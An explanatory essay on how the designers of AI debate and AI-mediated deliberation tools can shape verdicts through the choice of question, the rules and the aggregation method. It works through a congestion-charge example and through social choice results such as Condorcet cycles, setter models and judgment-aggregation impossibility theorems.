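# Agenda-setting power of those who design AI debate and deliberation tools

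## How the tools work and what their designers decide

AI debate and AI-mediated deliberation both combine the output of AI systems with the judgment of ordinary people. In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question and a human judge picks the winner. In an AI-mediated deliberation, the members of a group write their opinions on an issue, an AI system (the mediator) drafts a statement of their common ground, and the members rank, criticise or approve it. Researchers at OpenAI proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, dates from 2024.

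In both procedures, people without special expertise in the matter can give the verdict. Before they do, somebody has to choose the question, pick or train the AI systems and write the rules. "Designer" here means whoever does this, whether a company, a research group, a public body or several of them together. How much of the verdict do the designer's choices settle in advance?

### From the question to the verdict

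*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game between two AI systems, the debaters. Both receive a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Only one debater can win, so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge follows written instructions, and the paper gives a sample: "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

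Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge, who may have known none of this, can now decide, though neither debater has mentioned the beaches or the weather. Irving and colleagues intend a debate to follow a single line of argument like this. They rely on strong debaters to find the line that settles the matter, an idea they support with an analogy from complexity theory. The judge therefore sees only a small share of the relevant considerations, chosen by the debaters.

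Running an experiment takes many more decisions than the five steps mention. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) picked ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. They assigned the two statements to two copies of the same language model, Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words, and both wrote at the same time because earlier work had found that judges may favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also told each debater to keep to one coherent line of reasoning. The human judges said which statement they believed, and how confidently, before and after reading the debate. The debaters choose what to defend in the 2018 proposal, but here the researchers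 chose for them, understandably, since scoring the judges requires knowing the right answer.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Habermas Machine works. The group receives a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes a short paragraph of opinion. The system drafts many candidate statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and uses the predictions to run a simulated election. Members then rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner. The system produces revised statements, the members rank those too, and they choose between the first winner and the top revised statement. A round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

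Participants in a mediation contribute material that the judge of a debate does not, but they still answer a question that someone else gave them. Tessler and colleagues place the gathering of opinions outside the mediator's job. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. It does not include the choice of question among the things that any deliberative system typically has to handle, which it lists as how people's views enter, how the system combines them, and how the result changes when the views do.

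### Two uses for a verdict

Irving and colleagues wanted to use verdicts as a training signal. The debaters play against each other repeatedly and learn from the judge's decisions which arguments win. Because human time is expensive, another model learns to predict the human decisions and does most of the judging. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate. People who consult it later get answers shaped by verdicts they never saw, on questions they did not help choose.

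The other use is in public affairs, where the verdict serves as advice or as a decision. Tessler and colleagues open with the American system for allocating donated kidneys, which patients, doctors and advocates helped to rewrite through rounds of public consultation. The result was widely praised, but it took 20 years. AI mediation might make such exercises much faster. Most such verdicts are advice, though, and the body that receives them makes the final decision. For example, Stockholm's 2006 referendum on its congestion charge did not bind the government, as an interviewee explained in Streetsblog's *Stockholm Votes for Congestion Charge and Its Opponents* (2006).

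Verdicts used to train a model and verdicts used to guide public decisions need different standards. A training signal is good if it rewards correct answers, and on some questions the designer can check whether it does. A verdict on whether a city should charge drivers can't be checked this way, because the answer depends partly on how residents weigh their money and time against cleaner air. Its authority comes from who gave it and how. The same votes can still serve both purposes, since a company that supplies debaters to a city could keep the residents' votes and train its next model on them.

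### One hundred residents and a congestion charge

Suppose a city council is considering a charge for driving into the centre on weekdays. It picks 100 residents at random and asks them to judge a debate on the question "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?" A company supplies two AI debaters, one to argue yes and one to argue no. The residents read the exchange and vote in private, and the council publishes the tally as the residents' verdict.

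The Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly closely resembled this example, except that it used no AI debaters. In the autumn of 2019, 53 residents met over two weekends to consider congestion, air quality and public transport. Involve, a British charity for public participation, designed the process with input from an independent advisory group and from officers of the Greater Cambridge Partnership, the local body that would receive the recommendations. The division of labour in the table below is based on that assembly and the debate experiments, adapted to a city that buys its AI debaters from a company.

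| Choice | Who usually makes it | What the residents can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and its wording | The council and its officers | The final wording, without the rejected drafts | Nothing, unless the process includes a stage for amendments |
| The pair of answers | The council or the research team | Both answers | Usually nothing |
| The debaters and their training | The company | The name of the model, perhaps | Nothing |
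| The information debaters may use | Officers and the company, sometimes with an advisory group | Whatever the debaters cite | They can ask for more if the organisers take requests |
| The judging rules | The company or the research team | The full text | Nothing formally, though any resident can ignore them in private |
| The aggregation rule, which turns votes into a result | The council or the organisers | The rule, if the council publishes it | Nothing |
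| Which disputes reach the residents | The council, sometimes with software that sorts public comments | Very little | Nothing during the session |

A yes-or-no question about a charge would have hidden the main result in Cambridge. The assembly's open question was how to reduce congestion, improve air quality and provide better public transport. According to TransportXtra's *Response to Cambs citizens' assembly* (2020), members ranked closing roads to cars first. A flexible charge, the option closest to a congestion charge, came fifth of eight, and "no interventions" came last. Residents in the example cannot vote for road closures. Those who prefer closures might vote yes because they think anything is better than doing nothing, or no because they hope for something better, and the tally would record neither reason. The Cambridge ranking does not settle how a straight vote on a charge would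 have gone, but since "no interventions" came last, the charge might well have passed. The council could then have announced public support for a measure that the same people ranked behind four others.

The Cambridge members did not write the list of main measures either. An expert introduced it, and a booklet described each item. Members could add "supporting measures", which the organisers said might have no significant effect on the problem by themselves. Because the question was open, much of the designer's influence shifted from the question to the list. But Involve gave members five ballots. Three covered separate aspects of the question, one asked how strongly members supported or opposed each measure, and one asked for preferences on the question as a whole. Anyone who doubts the ranking can compare the ballots, which would not be possible with a single yes-or-no vote.

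Residents mostly have to trust the company about the debaters. Carro and colleagues used one model for both sides, which at least rules out a match between a strong model and a weak one. But Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict still leaves debaters free to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. This applies even when the debaters are evenly matched. The debater for the charge could open with children's asthma or with faster buses. Both points might be true, but each would give residents a different idea of what the charge is for. The debater makes these choices rather than the designer, although the designer's training strongly influences them.

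The information available to the debaters also limits their arguments. If the file holds only the council's own traffic forecast, both sides will probably argue from it. Cambridge had some protection against this because the advisory group checked the evidence for balance, and the organisers published the materials and streamed the presentations. When members asked for more about other cities, they received a selection of videos that the advisory group had reviewed.

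Judging rules can decide a close case. In the scheme of Irving and colleagues, a debater can win by exposing a flaw in one of its opponent's arguments, even if all the others stand. They concede that human judges may find this unintuitive. Under this rule, a resident who finds the case for the charge convincing overall should still vote against the charge if one of the claims for it is shown to be misleading. Instructions can also set the burden of proof. Undecided residents told to "vote no unless the case for the charge is proven" will split differently than if they were told to "vote for the stronger side."

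Designers also decide how votes are counted. If 54 residents vote yes, the charge passes under a simple majority and fails under a 60% threshold, and someone could have given good reasons for either rule before the vote. Irving and colleagues suggest taking the majority view of several judges, or giving more weight to people who judge better. Carro and colleagues counted judgments they had already collected both ways, and groups reached the right answer 62.5% of the time with plain voting and 65.3% with weighted voting. The difference is small, but it came entirely from the counting. For AI mediators, Tessler and colleagues call the aggregation rule a "transparent lever" and note that a designer could use it to amplify minority voices.

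Residents are least likely to notice the last item in the table. By the time they meet, the council may already have decided the price, the boundary of the zone, the exemptions and how to use the revenue. In Stockholm, the parties about to form the new government announced two weeks after the referendum that the money would go to road building. During the trial, it had gone to public transport.

Software can also do part of the selecting. *Agora* (2026), a paper on a tool for teaching people to find consensus, cites a list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies that includes helping to set the agenda. It also cites a worry that language models summarising public comments will concentrate too much interpretive power. *AI-Voyager* (2026) provides limited evidence from a tool that helps people examine the rules governing AI. Participants regarded their final judgments as their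 own, but the tool's suggested questions could still shape which issues they considered before reaching them.

### Agenda control, persuasion and miscounting

Agenda control is power over which questions and options people get to decide, in what form and in what order. It clearly includes choosing the question, the pair of answers and the disputes. It also clearly includes setting the judging and aggregation rules, which are part of the form. Training the debaters is a borderline case, because it affects the verdict through the arguments.

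Persuasion changes what people think about the options in front of them. The political scientist William Riker distinguished it from "heresthetics", a word he coined. Tulis (1991), in *Comment*, quotes him as applying it to "the manipulation of the structure of tastes and alternatives within which decisions are made". For Riker, rhetoric is persuasion, whereas in heresthetics conviction is secondary or plays no part. A debater who convinces a resident that the charge will cut asthma has persuaded her. A council that sets the charge against "no change" and leaves road closures off the ballot may alter the result without changing anyone's mind. The distinction is less clear when the wording of a question makes one consideration prominent, because that affects both the options and people's opinions of them.

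Fraudulent and honest miscounts are easier to distinguish from agenda control. Involve's preliminary report, *Greater Cambridge Citizens' Assembly on Congestion, Air Quality and Public Transport* (2019), corrects errors in the formula used to calculate two of the assembly's votes. Involve could go back and find the correct totals. A recount can't reveal that a council asked the wrong question, because the ballots are genuine and the total is correct.

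Choosing who votes is another power, and it can matter as much as setting the agenda. In Stockholm 53% voted yes, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, and 14 surrounding municipalities held their own, somewhat different referendums. The original plan included no way to consult these suburbs, Streetsblog reported, although many of their residents would pay the charge. When all the votes are added together, the yes share falls from a majority to 47.5%, though this total is rough because the questions differed and the suburbs that voted had chosen to do so.

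None of this requires bad faith, since somebody has to choose a question and any choice leaves others out. The council's choices can be tested by asking when the verdict would have changed under other designs that a fair-minded person could have defended before knowing the result. If the 100 residents back the charge under every such design, the council's choices mattered little. If they back it when the alternative is doing nothing but reject it when the alternative is road closures, the council can truthfully say that they preferred a charge to nothing, which is a much weaker claim than that they chose a charge. A model trained only on the first vote would learn that the charge is the better answer, but not what it was compared with.

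## Formal results on how an agenda can fix an outcome

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual opinions combine into group decisions, addressed agenda control long before AI debate systems existed. Most of its results assume that voters' opinions stay fixed and that the organisers count every ballot correctly, so any change in the outcome must come from the agenda.

### Three residents and three orders

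Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom have to choose between a congestion charge, road closures and no change. Ruth likes the charge best, but prefers closures to no change. Sam likes closures best, but prefers no change to paying the charge. Tom likes no change best, but prefers paying the charge to having his street closed.

| Resident | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Charge | Closures | No change |
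| Sam | Closures | No change | Charge |
| Tom | No change | Charge | Closures |

Ruth and Tom prefer the charge to closures. Ruth and Sam prefer closures to no change. Sam and Tom prefer no change to the charge. Each resident's ranking is consistent, but every option loses to another by 2 to 1. There is therefore no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) gives the same pattern, with letters in place of policies, as its example of the Condorcet paradox.

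If the council holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option in the second, it can arrange the votes in three ways.

| Opening vote | The winner then faces | Result if residents take each vote as it comes | Result if residents look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge or closures | No change | No change | Closures |
| Closures or no change | Charge | Charge | No change |
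| No change or charge | Closures | Closures | Charge |

If the residents vote for the option they prefer in each round, the option that enters last always wins. If they look ahead, the winner under each order changes. When the opening vote is between the charge and closures, for example, Ruth can see that the charge would then lose to no change, her last choice. She votes for closures instead, and they win both rounds. Every option still wins under one of the three orders, so a council that knows the residents' rankings and whether they look ahead can get any of the three results by choosing the order.

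### When the options have many parts

A congestion charge has a price, a boundary, exemptions and a plan for the revenue. Circular majorities are easier to find when more of these are open to change. Suppose the charge raises £9 million a year, and the starting plan gives £3 million to each of three districts. Ruth, Sam and Tom each live in a different one and care only about their own. The council makes three proposals in turn, and any money left over goes to administration.

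| Plan | Ruth's district | Sam's district | Tom's district | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | £3m | £3m | £3m | |
| Opening proposal | £4m | £4m | £0 | Ruth and Sam |
| Next proposal | £5m | £0 | £1m | Ruth and Tom |
| Final proposal | £0 | £1m | £2m | Sam and Tom |

A majority approved every step, and all three districts end up with less than they had at the start.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that this can happen under very general conditions when voters decide by majority among policies that vary along several dimensions. He assumed that each voter's preferences are continuous, meaning roughly that a tiny change in a policy doesn't cause a jump in how much the voter likes it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Except in extremely restrictive cases, a chain of majority votes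 then leads from almost any policy to almost any other. The chain can even end at a policy that every voter likes less than some available alternative, as in the example.

Schofield (1983), in *Generic Instability of Majority Rule*, worked out how many policy dimensions make majority rule unstable when preferences are smooth. The threshold, w(n), is 2 for an odd number of voters n and 3 for an even number. With at least w(n) dimensions, almost every possible set of preferences allows some majority to defeat any given policy. Above w(n), voting cycles are dense in the space of policies. At exactly w(n) + 1 dimensions, the space divides into a finite number of regions, and majority votes can lead from any point in a region to any other point in it. With more dimensions, there is only one region. If we count price, boundary, exemptions and revenue as four dimensions, this last case applies to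 a panel of 101 residents. A panel of 100 would need a fifth dimension, because 51 votes is a slightly larger share of 100 than of 101.

These theorems establish that a sequence of votes leading to a particular outcome exists. To use it, someone must know everyone's preferences and be able to choose each pair of options, and the voters must not consider where the sequence is leading.

### How often cycles occur

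Riker, who coined "heresthetics" for this kind of manoeuvre, concluded in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that if a different agenda would have produced a different winner, a majority result may reflect the skill of whoever arranged the vote as much as the wishes of the voters. He was arguing against populism. According to the Cato Institute's *Populist political choices are meaningless*, he defined it as the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Riker still favoured democracy, but a form in which no popular verdict is sacrosanct.

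Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, replied that cycles and agenda control are not harmful, frequent or irremediable enough to matter to the case for democracy. He went through Riker's historical examples, the most famous of which traced the American Civil War to a cycle that politicians had contrived. The cycle Riker found in the 1860 presidential election depended on his assumption that Lincoln's voters ranked Bell above Douglas. Mackie also pointed out that Riker presented spectacular cases of manipulation despite holding that it is hard or impossible to detect. Mackie (2009), *Other cycles debunked*, a chapter of the book that its publisher put online separately, deals with a supposed cycle in Congress over the Revenue Act of 1932. Blydenburgh had argued in 1971 that a majority opposed each of the sales, income and excise taxes (an excise is a tax on particular goods), but a majority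 had voted for the excise tax.

Recent election data mostly support Mackie. In elections where voters ranked the candidates, Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 99.63% of 538 American elections, 98.69% of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. But cycles do occur. In a 2022 school board race in Oakland, California, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

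Outcomes look less stable in small groups. Among 22,309 online polls, Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in only 73.62%. The polls with a winner averaged 33 ballots and nine choices, much closer in size to a citizens' panel ranking eight traffic measures than to an American election with 70,000 voters and five candidates. Some of the other polls had no winner because of ties, which are common in small groups. The share with a winner also varies by subject; *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a clear Condorcet winner in 86% of the rankings it collected but only 37% of its rankings of cities. In another 28% of the city rankings, some city was undefeated but tied with a rival, and in the remaining 35% or so, every city lost to at least one other.

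The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. Riker used this theorem to argue against the idea of a popular will. *Why Arrow's Theorem Matters for Political Theory* argues that critics who appeal to the rarity of cycles miss the point, even if cycles are rare.

The election data are also limited because they cover only candidates who made it onto the ballot, whereas McKelvey's theorem covers any policy someone could propose. A council that holds a single yes-or-no vote won't learn from it whether its residents' preferences contain a cycle, because the residents haven't ranked the options.

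### Take-it-or-leave-it offers

A designer can have a great deal of power even when majority preferences don't form a cycle. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) modelled an agenda setter, an official who makes one proposal on public spending. Voters can accept it or keep a fallback that the law has fixed in advance. The setter knows the voters' preferences and wants to spend as much as possible. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind people such as school superintendents, who may sincerely believe that the community needs the service they provide.

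Suppose a panel of 100 residents is voting on a daily congestion charge, and there is no charge at present. Two residents would ideally like a charge of £5, 49 would like less and 49 would like more. Preferences are symmetric, so each resident dislikes a charge £1 above their ideal as much as one £1 below it. If any charge could be proposed, £5 would win, because the two residents who want £5 would be joined by the 49 who want less in a vote against any higher charge, and by the 49 who want more in a vote against any lower one.

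But the council offers £9.90 or nothing. The residents in the middle want £5, so £9.90 is £4.90 too high for them and £0 is £5 too low. They vote for the charge, as do the 49 who want more than £5, and it passes by 51 votes to 49. Romer and Rosenthal count an indifferent voter as a yes, so under their assumption the council could propose as much as £10.

For a median ideal m and a fallback q below it, the highest winning offer is just under 2m − q. If the city already charged £2, that would be just under £8. If it charged £4, the highest winning offer would be just under £6, and if it charged £5 or more, the council couldn't win any increase. A worse fallback therefore helps the setter. Romer and Rosenthal note that, oddly, voters can be better off when officials may impose part of a tax without asking them. If the council could introduce a £4 charge on its own, the residents in the middle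 would pay just under £6, which is much closer to what they want than £9.90.

An AI debate on this question wouldn't remove the council's advantage. The debater against the charge could correctly tell residents that £5 would suit most of them better. But that gives them a reason to vote no only if they expect the council to propose £5 next, which the debater can't promise. Unlike in the model, the council may also control what happens after a no vote. If it announced that a no vote would mean cuts to bus services, and the residents in the middle disliked those cuts as much as a £12 charge, it could win approval for any charge below £12.

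Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In the model, there is one vote, everyone turns out, only the setter can make proposals, and the setter knows what voters want. Councils usually have to guess what voters want. An AI mediator that predicts how each participant would rank a draft, as the Habermas Machine does, could make that guess much more accurate.

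### Proposals that respond to each vote

In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a setter who makes proposals over a fixed number of rounds. In each round, she proposes a change to the current policy, and voters accept or reject it by majority vote. The policy in place after the last round takes effect. The setter can adapt each proposal to the votes so far, but she can't commit to future proposals in advance, and voters anticipate what she will do.

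Their opening example has four policies, w, x, y and z. With three voters, these rankings produce it:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z, which all three voters prefer to w. The setter still gets w in three rounds by proposing y, then x, then w.

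Farsighted voters go along with this because they anticipate the later rounds. In the last round, the setter will propose her favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. If the current policy is z, the result will be y; if it is y, the result will be x; and if it is x, the result will be w. In the opening round, two more rounds remain. If the voters accept y, those rounds will take them to x and then to w. If they reject it, the rounds will take them from z to y and then to x. They are therefore choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they accept y. All three would be happier if they could agree to reject every proposal and keep z, but voters 2 and 3 would break that agreement in the last round to get y.

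Earlier theory suggested that farsighted voters could restrain an agenda setter. The best she can get here is x if she must announce all her proposals in advance, but she can get w if she is able to respond to each vote.

Ali and colleagues prove that the example generalises under a condition they call manipulability. A choice is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is another that both the setter and a majority strictly prefer. Suppose the number of policies is finite, nobody is indifferent between any two, and the number of rounds is at least the number of policies minus one. Then the setter gets her favourite from any starting point if and only if the choice is manipulable. When policies vary continuously, she gets as close as she likes to her favourite with enough rounds, provided voters break ties consistently.

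The condition almost always holds when policies have three or more dimensions and everyone judges them by their distance from an ideal point. It holds even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter wants something far from their ideals. With one dimension, a setter whose ideal differs from the median voter's can't always get it. In the charge example, once £9.90 has passed, further rounds would not raise it, because no majority prefers a higher charge. But Ali and colleagues point out that a setter facing a decision with one or two dimensions can gain by bundling it with another issue, even one already settled as she wants. Adding transfers of money between voters also makes any choice manipulable, and three rounds are then enough under majority rule.

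A deadline helps the setter. In related models where voters can reconsider a policy forever, she has less power because there is no final round to reason back from. So the model is closer to a consultation in which the council redrafts its proposal after each vote until a fixed closing date than to a single debate. For the argument to hold, residents would still have to know how everyone else will vote, which is far more than most people know.

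Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, study a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns from trying it. They show that if the committee's choices never depend on the agenda, an interest group that forces its favourite policy through once can never reduce the number of times the committee adopts that policy, and may increase it. Suppose the committee would have chosen closures, the Condorcet winner, but a lobby gets the charge adopted for a year. The trial changes only what members think of the charge, so closures still beat every policy other than the charge. Next year's winner is therefore either the charge, which pleases the lobby, or closures. If closures win, the committee has tried the same two policies as if it had adopted closures first and the charge next. If the committee's choices do depend on the agenda, the trial can backfire by steering it towards some other policy.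 Rules that protect a committee from its chair can therefore make lobbying it less risky.

### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

These results are all about choosing between policies. A designer can also choose whether people vote on a conclusion or on the reasons for it. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom agree that the city should introduce the charge if and only if it would cut pollution and be fair to low earners.

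| Resident | Would it cut pollution? | Would it be fair to low earners? | Should the city introduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

A majority says no if the council asks whether to introduce the charge, but yes to both questions if it asks about pollution and fairness separately. The council can then report that residents have endorsed everything a charge requires. Theorists call this discrepancy the doctrinal paradox. Asking all three questions doesn't help much, because the majority's answers then contradict the standard that all three residents share.

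Dietrich (2013), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, asked which methods of combining judgments are immune to agenda manipulation. In his framework, an agenda X is a finite list of propositions together with their negations. At least three people each answer yes or no on every issue without contradicting themselves, and a rule F turns their sets of answers J₁, …, Jₙ into a collective set that must also be complete and consistent. An agenda's scope is every proposition that any such set of answers settles, whether or not it appears on the list. For example, votes on pollution and fairness settle whether the charge would meet both tests.

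Dietrich defines three kinds of agenda-insensitivity. In the table, G is the collective set of answers under agenda X, and G′ is the set the same people would produce under another available agenda, X′.

| Kind | What a change of agenda can't reverse | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | The collective answer on any proposition that appears on both agendas | p ∈ G ⇔ p ∈ G′, for every p in both X and X′ |
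| Full | The collective answer on any proposition within the scope of both, even if neither lists it | G entails p ⇔ G′ entails p, for every p in both scopes |
| Focal | The collective answer on any proposition within both scopes that everyone accepts | As for full, but only where every Jᵢ entails p |

In the doctrinal paradox, majority voting violates full insensitivity. One agenda lists only the conclusion, the other only the reasons, and both settle whether the charge passes the two tests. Majority voting also violates focal insensitivity, which seems a minimal requirement. Ruth might think the charge would only help people with asthma, Sam that it would only shorten delays, and Tom that it would only pay for better buses. If the group votes on each benefit separately, each fails 2 to 1, so the group's answers imply that the charge has none of them. If the group votes instead on whether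 the charge would have at least one of these benefits, all three say yes.

Dietrich's impossibility theorem concerns two properties of a rule:

- Independence: the collective answer on a proposition depends only on people's answers on that proposition. If p ∈ Jᵢ ⇔ p ∈ Jᵢ′ for every person i, then p ∈ F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ⇔ p ∈ F(J₁′, …, Jₙ′).
- Implicit consensus preservation: if everyone's answers entail something, so do the group's. Dietrich shows this to be equivalent to F(J₁, …, Jₙ) ∈ {J₁, …, Jₙ}, so that the group's set of answers always matches the complete set of at least one member.

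The theorem is that every rule with both properties is dictatorial if and only if the agenda has more than two issues and is not nested. A rule is dictatorial if, for some person i, F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ whatever the others think. An agenda is nested if its propositions can be arranged in a chain, p₁ ⊆ p₂ ⊆ … ⊆ pₘ, where each implies the next. For example, "The charge should be at most £2", "at most £5" and "at most £8" make a nested agenda, but pollution, fairness and the combination of the two do not.

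These properties matter because Dietrich also proves that basic insensitivity requires independence, and that focal insensitivity requires implicit consensus preservation if the group must adopt any full set of answers that everyone shares. A method that meets this mild requirement and is both basically and focally insensitive must therefore let one person make every decision on most agendas. Full insensitivity is even more demanding. On any agenda with more than one issue, the only rules that satisfy it are dictatorships and rules that return the same answers whatever people think.

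So no method of combining a panel's answers can make the outcome independent of the agenda unless it gives up something else. It could, for instance, leave some questions undecided, which Dietrich's framework doesn't allow. He notes that he has shown opportunities for manipulation but hasn't modelled whether anyone would take them. He also assumes that people's answers don't depend on which questions are on the list. If they do, the designer has even more room to influence the outcome.

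### Conditions that limit the designer

The order of votes doesn't affect the outcome when one option is a Condorcet winner. Suppose that Tom comes to prefer closures to the charge. Closures now beat both alternatives by 2 to 1 and win whichever way the council arranges the rounds. Anesi and Yu cite the general result that majority voting in successive pairs is immune to changes of agenda if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. But this assumes that the winner is among the options put to the vote. If the council asks only about the charge and no change, the residents will choose no change, though most of them prefer closures. The £5 charge in the setter model was also a Condorcet winner, and the council got a charge of £9.90 by leaving it out.

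A Condorcet winner can also lose because of the counting rule. Todd and Volić recount that in the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten each of the other candidates one to one. But the city used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the last-place candidate and transfers that candidate's votes, and Bob Kiss won. A simple count of first choices would have elected Kurt Wright. Whoever chose the rule effectively chose which of the three became mayor, even though the ballots contained no cycle.

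After Tom's change of mind, the residents' preferences fit on a single line, running from the charge through closures to no change, and each resident likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. When preferences have this shape, the median voter's favourite beats or ties every other option. Nested agendas have a similar property, and Dietrich shows that majority voting on them always returns the median person's full set of answers. Discussion may itself bring a group's preferences closer to one line, a possibility that experimenters have tested. But the designer also has some influence over the number of dimensions, since a question about the price alone has one and a question about a complete scheme has several.

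A factual question with two exhaustive answers gives an agenda-setter the least room to fix the outcome. "Would a £5 charge reduce traffic in the centre by at least 10% in its first year?" has no third answer that a council could omit, and a cycle needs at least three options. Most experiments on AI debate use questions of roughly this sort. However, this protection holds only if the group votes on the question itself. Dietrich gives the example of a central bank whose three board members reject, by 2 to 1, the proposition that prices will rise. The chair, who wants the opposite verdict, replaces that proposition with two others: that the economy will grow, and that growth would bring inflation. Each passes 2 to 1, and together they imply that prices will rise.

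In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May gave the best-known defence of majority rule for a single vote between two options. He proved that it is the only rule that always gives an answer (allowing for ties), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds positively to votes, meaning that a tied option wins if one voter changes their mind in its favour. Suppose 50 residents vote for the charge and 50 for no change. If they all switched sides, equal treatment of the options would require the result to switch too. But the count would still be 50 each, and equal treatment of voters means that only the count matters, so the result must also stay the same, which is possible only if it is a tie. If one opponent then switches to supporting the charge, the charge must win, and more votes can't hurt it.

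May's theorem gives a city good grounds to object to some judging rules. A 60% threshold and an instruction that undecided residents vote no both treat the two options differently. Under the threshold, for example, the charge would need 60 votes to pass, while no change would need only 41 to survive. But the theorem requires equal treatment only for the two options on the ballot. With the rankings that Ruth, Sam and Tom started with, the charge beats closures, closures beat no change, and no change beats the charge, so the council's choice of which two to put on the ballot decides the outcome. Each of the three possible votes meets all of May's conditions.

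## What the theory of AI debate takes as given

Most results on agendas treat votes as expressions of preference, so the group has no right answer to find. Irving and colleagues instead considered questions that have right answers, but ones the judge cannot find or even check alone. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, two debaters trying to win will do best by telling the truth, and a judge who knows far less than either can still reach the right verdict. The mathematical argument for this comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

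### How a limited judge could settle hard questions

In the mathematical version, the judge is an algorithm, H, that marks a statement true or false in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the statement's length. Each extra turn of debate lets the same judge settle a class of questions at least as large as before, and probably larger. In the table, q is the question, ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀y means "for every y".

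| Procedure | Formula | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H(q) | P |
| One debater offers evidence x, and the judge checks it | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| The other debater replies with y before the judge decides | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| The number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) | PSPACE |

NP contains problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, even though they may take a long time to find, such as making a bus timetable without clashes. The formula for a debate with one statement and one reply is true if the first debater can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever the other replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

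Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose one debater, the claimant, says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The claimant must also say how many there are up to 50. If it correctly says 15, it has committed itself to 11 between 51 and 100, which is one too many. The other debater, the challenger, points to that half, and the claimant has to split it again. After at most seven splits, the claimant is left defending the claim that a single number, perhaps 99, is prime, and the judge can see that 99 is 3 × 33. The judge only has to add, subtract and test one number, even for the primes up to a billion, where 30 splits would be enough.

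In "AI safety via debate", Irving, Christiano and Amodei prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves the problem. They call these arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's limits need not prevent correct verdicts, but it doesn't show that human judges meet its conditions.

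### What the theorem holds fixed

The question is an input to the theorem. A debater can win by showing that an answer is wrong, but the proof gives debaters no way to show that someone should have asked a different question.

The theorem also covers only yes-or-no problems, although the game Irving and colleagues describe allows open answers. In their holiday example, either debater can name any destination, so the first has to name the best one, or its opponent will name a better one and win. The same freedom would have removed the council's advantage in the take-it-or-leave-it vote on a £9.90 charge. If the debaters could propose any charge and the residents voted between the two proposals, the first debater would have to propose £5, because £5 beats every other charge. But open answers don't help when preferences are circular. With Ruth, Sam and Tom as judges, any first proposal would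 lose to one of the others, so the second debater would always win.

The theory also takes the judge's standard as fixed. Someone picks the problem, then chooses a judge to fit it. This is easy when the problem is about primes, since everyone agrees on what a prime is. But if the question is "Should the city introduce a congestion charge?", one resident might accept any charge that cuts pollution, while another might accept only a charge that costs low earners nothing. An ideal debate would lead each resident to the answer their own standard implies, but the theorem doesn't rank the standards.

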